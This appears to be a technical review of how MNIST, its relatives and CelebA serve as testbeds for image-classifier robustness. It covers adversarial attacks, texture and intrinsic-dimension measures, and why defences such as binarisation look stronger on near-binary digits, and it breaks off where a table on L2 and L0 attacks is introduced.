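# MNIST-like datasets and CelebA as testbeds for robustness research: what their narrow range of textures hides

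## The datasets and the kinds of robustness tested on them

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers call it robust if its answers stay correct under changes that should not matter, such as a little noise, a new background or a greater distance from the object. To compare methods for making classifiers robust, they need a testbed, which is a dataset with a procedure and a score. They have long used MNIST and its relatives, which hold small grayscale pictures of single digits, letters or garments, and CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces. These datasets are familiar and take little compute, but they leave out much of the variety of ordinary photographs, so a method can succeed on them for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.

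### MNIST and its relatives

MNIST first appeared in 1998 and contains 70,000 handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they drew the digits from two collections held by NIST, the American standards agency, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The students' digits are harder to read, so LeCun and colleagues mixed the two collections in equal parts. They used 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing, with no writer in both sets.

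NIST's original images were bilevel, with every pixel either black or white. LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, kept its proportions, and put its centre of mass at the middle of a 28 by 28 image. Grey appears only because the shrinking smoothed the edges of the strokes, so most pixels in a typical image are still pure background or pure ink.

Classifying MNIST digits is easy by present standards. LeCun and colleagues list results in which even a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, gets 88% of the test digits right. By 2012 a committee of 35 convolutional networks (networks that scan an image with small learned filters) had cut the error to 0.23%. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues note in *EMNIST* (2017) that several groups had passed 99.7% accuracy, a level at which mislabeled digits become a concern. They thought MNIST had become more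 a way to check that a system works than a meaningful benchmark.

EMNIST, by Cohen and colleagues, adds handwritten letters and has 814,255 characters in up to 62 classes. They made it in much the same way as MNIST. They took binary scans, blurred them slightly, cropped and centred each character, and shrank the result to 28 by 28 pixels. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a similar dataset for cursive Japanese, Kuzushiji-MNIST or KMNIST, which has 70,000 characters in ten classes, taken from 35 books printed in the 18th century.

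Fashion-MNIST departs further from handwriting. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built it from 70,000 of the online retailer Zalando's product photographs, all professional front views against a light-grey background. They left out white garments because these hardly stand out against that background. They then trimmed the margins of each photograph, reduced its longest edge to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns, sharpened it, centred it, inverted its brightness and removed its colour.

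All three relatives are harder than MNIST, but not necessarily because their images are richer. In a comparison by Xiao and colleagues, a support vector machine, a standard classifier from before deep learning, scores 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to more complex shapes and textures. Clanuwat and colleagues instead point out that at 28 by 28 pixels in grey, shirts, T-shirts and coats look so alike that people get only 83.5% right. On that account, much of the difficulty comes from information lost in the conversion. KMNIST is hard because one class can contain several quite different ways of writing the same sound.

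### CelebA

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA to train programs that describe faces. *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the official page from the Hong Kong laboratory MMLAB, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Each image comes with the positions of five facial landmarks and with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as blond hair, eyeglasses or smiling, which a professional labelling company supplied. The colour images measure 178 by 218 pixels, according to UCF's *CelebA* page. Liu and colleagues divided the data by person, so that nobody in the training images appears in the test images.

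MMLAB advertises CelebA's "large pose variations and background clutter", but the dataset can still be narrow, partly because of the version people use. The download includes ready-cropped images in which each face is positioned by its landmarks. *Facial Attributes* (2018), an early study of adversarial attacks on attribute classifiers, used that version, yet it still describes the dataset as having poses from frontal to full profile, varied lighting and expressions, and objects that hide part of the face. CelebA therefore contains fairly varied faces, but it is narrow as a set of images because every picture shows the same kind of object at about the same size and place.

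CelebA's images are also similar in style, because professional photographers took them and the subjects were celebrities. Liu and colleagues evidently saw this as a limitation, because they gathered another 3,876 faces that ordinary users had photographed with mobile phones, to check their face detector on a different source.

### Four kinds of test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. The usual limit on the alteration is a perturbation budget, written ε, under the L-infinity norm: with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, no single pixel may change by more than ε. For a classifier *f* and *n* test images *x* with true labels *y*, robust accuracy is

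$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

where the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1. The bracket is worth 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the minimum gives credit for an image only if no permitted change fools the classifier.

Researchers can't try every permitted change to an image, so they run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This can only overstate the model's true accuracy under the worst permitted changes. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, returns any pixel that has moved too far to within the permitted limit, and repeats, typically for 20 steps or more. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports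 accuracy under attack alongside certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier proves that no permitted change can cause a misclassification, and the true accuracy lies between the two.

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) reports that a small convolutional network had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified test images) of 98.63% on MNIST. Under PGD, its accuracy fell to 75.14% at a budget of 0.10 and to 0.41% at 0.30. The network recognised one image of a 7 with 99.9% confidence, but after a simpler one-step attack at 0.15 it classified the image as a 1 with 71% confidence.

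In a corruption test, the researcher applies a change such as noise, blur or fog to the test images, without reference to any particular model, and measures how far accuracy drops. For instance, someone might train a network on clean digits and then test it on increasingly blurred ones. The result is an average over images and corruptions, with no adversary searching for the worst case.

Other tests concern spurious correlations, links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not in general. In CelebA few men are blond, so a classifier that should detect blond hair may come to rely on signs of gender. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, follow the usual procedure, which sorts the test images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and scores the model on the group where it does worst:

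$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

Here *g* runs over the groups and *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of images in group *g*. The minimum is used because an average can hide poor accuracy on a small group. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of 9,900 ordinary images and on 40% of 100 exceptions. Its average accuracy is 98.4%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%.

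The last kind of test changes the size, position or pose of the object. In *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) made versions of Fashion-MNIST with garments from half to twice the original size. They trained networks at one size and tested them at others. In a second version, they also shifted the garments away from the centre.

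### Ways of being narrow

Critics often say that these datasets have "narrow textures". Strictly, texture means repeated or fine-grained surface pattern, as distinct from outline and colour, but the phrase often refers to several limits at once, and not every dataset has all of them.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Plain strokes | Some fabric pattern, much of it lost in shrinking | Skin, hair, some clothing |
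| Spread of pixel values | Mostly two values | Many greys on the garment | Photographic range |
| Colour | None | None | Full |
| Background | Empty | Empty | Visible around the head |
| Size and position | Nearly fixed | Longest edge always 28 pixels, centred | Nearly fixed |
| Pose | Upright, with the slant of handwriting | Front view | Frontal to profile |
| Resolution | 28 × 28 | 28 × 28 | 178 × 218 |
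| Classes | 10 | 10 | 40 yes-or-no attributes |

Datasets related to MNIST tend to add variety in only one or two respects. EMNIST has six times as many classes as MNIST, but its images are otherwise the same near-binary strokes on an empty background. A method that works on both has passed nearly the same test twice. Fashion-MNIST adds both grey levels and a little texture, so if a result changes there, a researcher cannot tell from the change alone which of the two was responsible.

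Pixel values influence the perturbation budgets commonly used for each dataset. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, but only 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The larger MNIST budget is almost ten times the larger CIFAR-10 one, so "robust at the standard budget" means very different things on the two datasets.

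### Why researchers still use them

Xiao and colleagues attribute MNIST's popularity to its small size, which lets people try out an idea quickly, and to the ready-made functions for loading it in every machine-learning library. Small size helps most when the computation is heavy. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which studies proofs of robustness that hold despite a computer's rounding errors, uses MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR-10. An MNIST image has 784 input values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

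Control is the better scientific reason for using these datasets. MNIST digits are greyscale, so an experimenter who tints them decides exactly how often colour matches the label. CelebA allows less control because the correlations are already in the photographs, but researchers can use its 40 labelled attributes to define groups without paying for new labels. Simplicity can also help in diagnosis. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses Fashion-MNIST for its moderate complexity and well-studied baselines, and pairs it with a very small network to make the course of each attack easier to follow.

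Researchers also use these datasets out of habit, and because a new method has to be compared with earlier ones that were tested on them. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it meets later. They test on MNIST, Coloured MNIST and CelebA among other "widely used benchmarks". *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) also includes Coloured MNIST and CelebA. Both papers add Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto natural backgrounds. Since digits and faces are now often just part of a set of tests, it matters how much a paper's claims rely on them.

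### The question of validity

In a typical result, method A scores higher than method B on some testbed, and the usual conclusion is that A makes classifiers more robust. That conclusion is valid only if the difference in score reflects a difference in robustness, which can fail in two places.

A proposed sign of robustness may not track robustness even on the dataset being tested. Durgule compared Fashion-MNIST networks trained to resist attacks of different strengths and recorded each attack step by step. Researchers had proposed the rise in the model's error and the steadiness of the attack's direction as signs of robustness, but both looked much the same in networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before a network gave a wrong answer distinguished the networks better.

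A robustness property may also hold on simple images but not on others. Perzanowski and Lindeberg built their rescaled datasets for this reason. Earlier experiments had shown that networks of their type could recognise MNIST digits at sizes missing from the training data, but not whether they could do the same for images with more complex structure.

Hummel and colleagues tested a small defence on digits that PGD had altered at a budget of 0.15. They rounded every pixel to one of 16 grey levels, and accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. They present this as a partial remedy and warn against reading much into it, and some arithmetic suggests an even more modest reading. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, a black pixel that the attack has raised to 0.15 rounds down to 0.133, and a white pixel lowered to 0.85 rounds up to 0.867. For pure black and white pixels, the rounding therefore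 shrinks the attack from 0.15 to 0.133. A straight line between the accuracies that Hummel and colleagues measured at 0.10 and 0.15 gives about 47% at that strength, close to the defence's result, though the match may be partly luck. In a photograph, where pixels start from every shade, rounding would enlarge about as many changes as it reduced. Even on digits, a budget of 0.17 would round up to 0.2 and make the attack stronger.

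## How to measure the range of textures and variation in a dataset

The rounding defence helps on digits because most of their pixels are already black or white. A researcher can see this by inspecting the data, without attacking a model, and can check for other kinds of narrowness the same way. No single measurement covers every kind, and a dataset that looks narrow on one measure can look reasonably varied on another.

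### Pixel values

The simplest check is a histogram, a count of how many pixels take each value from black to white. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) plots histograms for MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST's pixels cluster near black and white, while CIFAR-10's spread over the whole range. Ding and colleagues also smoothed the MNIST digits to make them less binary and pushed the pixels of the CIFAR-10 photographs towards black or white. Networks trained to resist attacks differed greatly in robustness across these versions, even though the pictures still showed the same things.

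Entropy condenses the histogram into one number. If *p*<sub>v</sub> is the share of an image's pixels that have the value *v*, then

$$H=-\sum_{v}p_v\log_2 p_v$$

With 256 grey levels, the entropy *H* cannot exceed 8 bits. An image that is four-fifths black and one-fifth white has an entropy of 0.72 bits, or 0.09 of the maximum. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports a median of 0.925 for CIFAR-10 on a similar normalised scale, and describes MNIST's values as low.

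Low entropy means that an image uses few shades, but entropy doesn't measure how they are arranged. A fine checkerboard has the same histogram as a square that is black on the left and white on the right. Texture depends on arrangement, so no description of single pixels can capture it, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain in their survey *From BoW to CNN*. The grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a classic remedy from the 1970s, counts how often each pair of values occurs at a fixed distance. Neighboring pixels always differ on the checkerboard, while in the half-and-half square they differ only along the line down the middle.

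Compressed file size is a cruder measure that also reflects how pixels are arranged, since images with regular patterns compress well. *Assessing the Impact of Image Dataset Features on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2024) uses it alongside entropy. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) compresses whole datasets and finds MNIST among the simplest and Food-101, a set of food photographs, among the most complex. However, compressed size also depends on the number of images. Dropping 10,000 of 50,000 MNIST digits cuts the size by a fifth but leaves the variety about the same. Random noise compresses worst of all, so graininess can make a dataset seem more varied than it is.

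### Local variance and high-frequency energy

Two other measures deal with fine detail directly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use both to check how much texture a filter removes from an image. For local variance, they divide a greyscale image into *N* windows that do not overlap, compute the variance of the pixel values in each window *w*, and take the average:

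$$\mathrm{LV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\mathrm{Var}(w)$$

Take two windows of 3 by 3 pixels, *A* from the inside of a thick digit stroke and *B* from cloth with a diagonal weave:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.5&0.7\\0.5&0.7&0.3\\0.7&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Every pixel in *A* equals the mean, so the variance is 0. In *B*, the mean is 0.5; three pixels equal it and six differ from it by 0.2, so the variance is 6 × 0.2² / 9, or about 0.027. A low average local variance over a whole image therefore means that most of its surfaces are flat.

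A high average is harder to interpret, because edges can raise it as well as texture. Suppose a third window lies on the edge of a stroke, with one black column and two white ones. Its mean is 2/3 and its variance is 2/9, or 0.222, more than eight times that of the cloth. Strokes in MNIST are only a few pixels wide, so many windows that contain ink also contain an edge, and MNIST could well score higher than a set of softly lit fabrics. Looking at the spread of the window variances as well as their average helps, because digits should give many zeros and some large values, while a textured surface should give moderate values nearly everywhere.

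High-frequency energy has a similar weakness. The Fourier transform, written ℱ below, rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). The measure is the share of the total energy that belongs to the set *H*<sub>r</sub> of waves with a frequency above some cut-off *r*:

$$\mathrm{HFE}=\frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in H_r}|\mathcal{F}(x)_{u,v}|^2}{\sum_{(u,v)}|\mathcal{F}(x)_{u,v}|^2}$$

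A smooth or blurred image has a low value. A high value does not necessarily indicate texture, because sharp outlines and noise also contain fine waves.

Neither number is of much use for comparing datasets unless the researcher adapts the settings to the image size. Burgert and colleagues set both the window width and the cut-off to 11, which suits their purpose because they compare each image with a filtered copy of itself. An 11×11-pixel window covers 15% of an MNIST image but only 0.24% of a 224×224-pixel photograph.

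Ordinary photographs provide a point of reference because the power of the waves in them falls roughly with the square of their frequency, so waves twice as fine have a quarter of the power. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) fitted exponents of 2.1 for CIFAR-10 and 2.05 for 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A dataset with a very different exponent does not have the statistics of photographs. An exponent near 2 is weaker evidence because it describes an average over all images, which could hide a lack of variety among them.

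According to *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026), the statistics of a large and varied image set should also be the same everywhere in the frame. MNIST and the aligned version of CelebA depart from this by design. A researcher can check a dataset by averaging all its images. The average of varied photographs should be nearly uniform, while the average of aligned faces is a blurred face.

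### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which images vary, which is usually far smaller than the number of pixels. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) changed between pictures, so the intrinsic dimension should be 3.

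Many estimators work from the distances between neighbouring images. If images vary along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a surface it takes in four times as many, and in *d* dimensions 2<sup>d</sup> times as many. In high dimensions, therefore, most of an image's neighbours lie at nearly the same distance from it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, use a maximum-likelihood estimator that turns this into a formula. If *T*<sub>j</sub> is the distance from image *x* to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at *x* from *k* neighbours is

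$$\hat d(x)=\frac{k-1}{\ln(T_k/T_1)+\ln(T_k/T_2)+\dots+\ln(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

With three neighbours at distances 5, 8 and 10, this gives 2.2. With distances of 8, 9 and 10, which are closer together, it gives 6.1. For a whole dataset, Pope and colleagues average the inverse of this estimate over all images and then invert the result. They checked the method on artificial dog pictures from a generator with ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates settled at around ten. For real datasets they found the following:

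| Dataset | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

MNIST is the narrowest of the four at every setting. CelebA is broader and matches CIFAR-10 with 20 neighbours, but its estimate is the least stable, nearly tripling between *k* = 3 and *k* = 20. Pope and colleagues write that the order of the datasets does not depend on *k*, but in their own figures CelebA ranks below CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, at the two smaller settings and above it at the two larger ones.

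ImageNet's higher dimension may be partly due to its larger images. In the table, its dimension is more than three times MNIST's, but it was about twice MNIST's when Pope and colleagues took pairs of classes and resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels. Using only two classes at a time may also have narrowed the gap. Studies disagree about whether resolution affects dimension. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, report that it does not, whereas *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found that shrinking MNIST and KMNIST images can lower their dimension. The latter paper also reports a higher dimension for Fashion-MNIST than for either of those datasets, and suggests that this is because garments fill more of the frame, which leaves more room for variation.

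The absolute numbers are not very reliable. The eight estimators in the 2025 survey give values from 3.5 to 25.7 for the sculpted face and from 7.9 to 84.7 for MNIST's digit 1. The same method produced the highest value both times, and without it the range for the digit is 7.9 to 15.4. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites a network that reconstructs MNIST digits accurately from only five numbers. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) cites estimates of 66 to 152 per digit from methods that use image-generating diffusion models.

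Even the order of datasets can change with the method. Using DANCo, which estimates intrinsic dimension from both the distances and the angles between neighbours, Huang and colleagues get 20.4 for MNIST's digit 3 and only 18.8 for CIFAR-10's birds. After they correct for a mismatch in the angles, the estimate for the birds rises to 34.0, while the one for the digit barely changes, at 20.2. They trace the mismatch to differences in contrast between photographs. Low-contrast images tend to lie closer to all the others, so they appear too often as neighbours and distort the angles. For ImageNet's koalas, evening out the contrast raised the uncorrected estimate from 24.9 to 72.2. A comparison between datasets therefore needs the same estimator, the same *k*, the same resolution and some check on contrast.

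Intrinsic dimension also counts directions of variation without identifying them. A thousand photographs of one brick wall, taken from different angles and in different light, would have several dimensions but only one texture. In CelebA, the directions could be pose, lighting, expression or background. The estimate doesn't use the labels either, so Konz and Mazurowski measure label sharpness, which is high when two images can look very alike and still have different labels. Label sharpness was typically about two and a half times as high in radiology datasets as in natural-image ones, even though the two groups overlapped in intrinsic dimension. Networks trained on datasets with higher label sharpness were easier to attack.

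Direct measurements of CelebA's range of textures are hard to find. *Global Texture Enhancement for Fake Face Detection in the Wild* (2020) computed texture contrast from co-occurrence matrices on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of the dataset, but only to compare real faces with generated ones, which had less contrast. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), a study of how to generate images without exposing private data, rates images by entropy and "texture complexity" and includes CelebA among its datasets, but it does not aim to compare CelebA's range with that of other photographs. *PCAE* (2026) calls even the intrinsic dimension of CelebA "highly challenging" to estimate, because nobody can observe the factors that produced the faces. The claim that CelebA has a narrow range of textures seems to rest on all its pictures showing faces, not on a measured comparison.

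### What averages and covariances already capture

Another way to judge a dataset is by how well simple statistics can reproduce its images. The first moment of a class is the average value of each pixel, and the second moments describe how each pair of pixels varies together. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 784 averages and 307,720 variances and covariances. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated images that matched these statistics for each class, kept pixel values within the permitted range, and were otherwise as random as possible. The fake MNIST digits are clearly recognisable. Fakes of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are less so, and the fake CIFAR-10 images look nothing like the birds, ships or trucks they are meant to show.

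Belrose and colleagues also trained networks on real images and tested them on the synthetic ones at intervals during training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the synthetic images rose early and then fell as the networks became sensitive to more complex structure. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it later fell very little. They think this is probably because the first two moments of these datasets are enough to produce "very realistic-looking samples", though they show examples from MNIST and not Fashion-MNIST.

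A classifier can therefore do well on these datasets using averages and pairwise relations between pixels, and a method that works on them may never have been tested on anything more complex. The lack of texture is probably only part of the reason. Because the digits are centred, a given pair of pixels has much the same role in every image of a class, whereas in CIFAR-10 a wing or an ear can appear almost anywhere. Aligned faces might also be easy to reproduce from averages and pairwise relations for the same reason, but Belrose and colleagues did not test CelebA.

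### Whether classifiers use texture

A lack of texture matters for robustness only if classifiers rely on texture, and evidence from 2018 suggested that they rely on it heavily. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures into 1,280 images. Four standard networks had classified all the original pictures correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. In all, 97 people took part in this and eight related experiments.

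When people chose one of the two conflicting categories, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the figure was only 22.1%, with the other 77.9% matching the texture. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither category, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

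They then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more robust to most kinds of distortion, but not to blur. A further comparison tested how well local detail alone predicts the label. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet images, but for only 10% of the repainted images when they trained and tested it on those.

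Burgert and colleagues found three faults in the cue-conflict experiment. The textures were not pure, because they included colour and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. Finally, people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already tested the influence of the background. As the background changed gradually from plain white to the original texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly.

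Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 by 6 grid to also break up local shapes, the parts of an object. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories, and this time the people chose from written names. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

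| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when texture is reduced. When local shape is disrupted, it keeps only 28%, while people keep 76%. Modern training narrows the gap considerably, so the dependence on local shape is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

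The comparison is uneven, however, because the filter only about halved the texture, leaving 55% of the local variance and 49% of the high-frequency energy, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% on the corresponding score for shape. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy more, but it would also have damaged the edges, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter removes one feature cleanly. They also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the distinctions are finer, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with texture reduced and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape still mattered more, but the loss from reducing texture was nearly twice as large as in the easier test.

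Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also criticise the 2018 images, but give texture a larger role than Burgert and colleagues do. They point out that a ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either cue, since 8% right on shape and 2% on texture gives the same ratio as 80% and 20%. Their test uses separate, cleaner pictures of shapes and of textures. On these, ResNet-50's bias towards texture is 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to an even split, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones made more use of both cues. The even split makes it hard to dismiss texture as unimportant, but it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs, because Kim and colleagues chose ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture.

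The answer also depends on the kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues repeated their test with ResNet-50s trained on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and remote-sensing images. For photographs, shuffling the pieces did the most damage. The models relied heavily on colour for most of the medical datasets, but not for chest X-rays, which have none. Reducing texture caused a substantial loss on all five remote-sensing datasets, perhaps because classes such as fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

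### What a low-texture dataset leaves out

A dataset with almost no texture cannot test whether a classifier relies on texture. Smoothing the inside of an MNIST stroke barely changes the image, so a network that stays accurate afterwards may still rely on texture in other images. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a method meant for aerial images.

For research on everyday photographs, MNIST's narrow range of local shapes may matter more than its lack of texture. The networks in Burgert and colleagues' experiments depended most on local shape, and MNIST has only a small set of local shapes, such as the bends, ends and crossings of strokes. They always appear near the middle of an empty background, almost entirely in two shades. Printing a fabric pattern on the digits would leave most of these limits unchanged.

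The complaint fits CelebA less well, since its photographs contain some texture and its estimated intrinsic dimension is close to that of CIFAR-10 at the larger settings of *k*. To test whether texture matters for a CelebA task, such as detecting blond hair, a researcher could train a network on that task, apply the bilateral filter to the test images and measure how much accuracy drops. Measuring local variance before and after filtering would show whether the images had any texture to remove.

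## Adversarial robustness on nearly black-and-white images

Defences against adversarial examples look far better on MNIST than on photographs. Ding and colleagues cite results for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks generated against it as it learns. Under the strongest known attacks, such networks correctly classified 89.3% of MNIST digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, but only 45.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs when the limit was much smaller, at 8/255. The best clean accuracies on the two datasets differed by less than three percentage points. A simpler possible explanation for the gap than texture is that most MNIST pixels are black or white, and an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 cannot turn black into white.

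### Rounding an attack away

Suppose a defence applies binarisation, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the network receives the image. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, which rounds back to 0. Lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 achieves nothing either, because 0.7 rounds to 1. A grey pixel at 0.6 is different. It normally rounds to 1, but the attacker can lower it to 0.3, which rounds to 0. In general, a pixel with value *v* is safe whenever

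$$|v-0.5|>\varepsilon$$

At a budget of 0.3, only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 are open to attack. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% (about 47 of 784) lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

A mid-grey pixel in a photograph, with a value of 128/255, rounds to white, but an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can lower it to 120/255, which rounds to black. Rounding has then turned a change of 0.03 into a change of 1. Few pixels lie so close to the middle, though. If a photograph used all 256 values equally often, the attacker could flip only about 6% of its pixels, about the same share as on MNIST.

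For photographs, the bigger problem is that rounding discards information the classifier needs. Rounding leaves digits almost intact, but when Ding and colleagues binarised CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 95.0% to 80.3%. Finer rounding keeps more of the picture but loses the protection. Sixteen evenly spaced levels are 17/255 apart, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 can push 16 of every 17 pixel values into a neighbouring level. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied more sophisticated rounding schemes and concluded that these would probably work only on the simplest datasets.

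Tramèr and colleagues put binarisation in front of an ordinary convolutional network that had no adversarial training. They attacked it with full knowledge of the network, using a many-step method with a budget of 0.3. It misclassified at most 11.4% of the digits, about as good as the best adversarially trained network of the time. They suggested that this shortcut may explain why success on MNIST had been so hard to repeat on ImageNet, where nobody knew of an equally simple way to clean up an attacked image.

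They also got around both defences with simple changes to the images. When they rotated the digits by 20 degrees and ran the same attack, the rounding network and the adversarially trained one each classified only 65% correctly, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, both networks' accuracy fell below 50%.

### What adversarial training learns on MNIST

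The adversarially trained network in that comparison came from Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. When they inspected its first layer, they found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter can't detect an edge or a pattern, because it reads one pixel at a time. Apart from a scaling factor, its output for a pixel *x* is

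$$h(x)=\max(0,\;x-\beta)$$

where β is a threshold that the network learned. With β at 0.3, a black pixel gives 0 whether or not the attacker has raised it to 0.3. In effect, the first layer produced three copies of the digit, each with a different threshold, so adversarial training had arrived at something close to binarisation by itself. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same kind of single-weight filters in another network trained against L-infinity attacks on MNIST.

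The filter only partly resembles rounding. If β is 0.3, a white pixel gives an output of 0.7, which falls to 0.4 if the attacker lowers the pixel to 0.7. The filter therefore protects the background but not the white pixels of the digit. Madry and colleagues also tried to build the changes they had observed into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the result on every test image. Adversarial training must therefore have done more than find thresholds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* similarly reports no consistent relation between the number of single-weight filters in a network and its final performance.

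### Attacks under other norms

If the protection comes from thresholds, it should depend heavily on the limit of 0.3 per pixel. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested this by measuring changes in two other ways. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, so it allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, by any amount. For each image and each norm, they ran a collection of attacks and kept the smallest change that fooled the network. The table gives the median of those changes and the accuracy when changes are limited to a fixed size.

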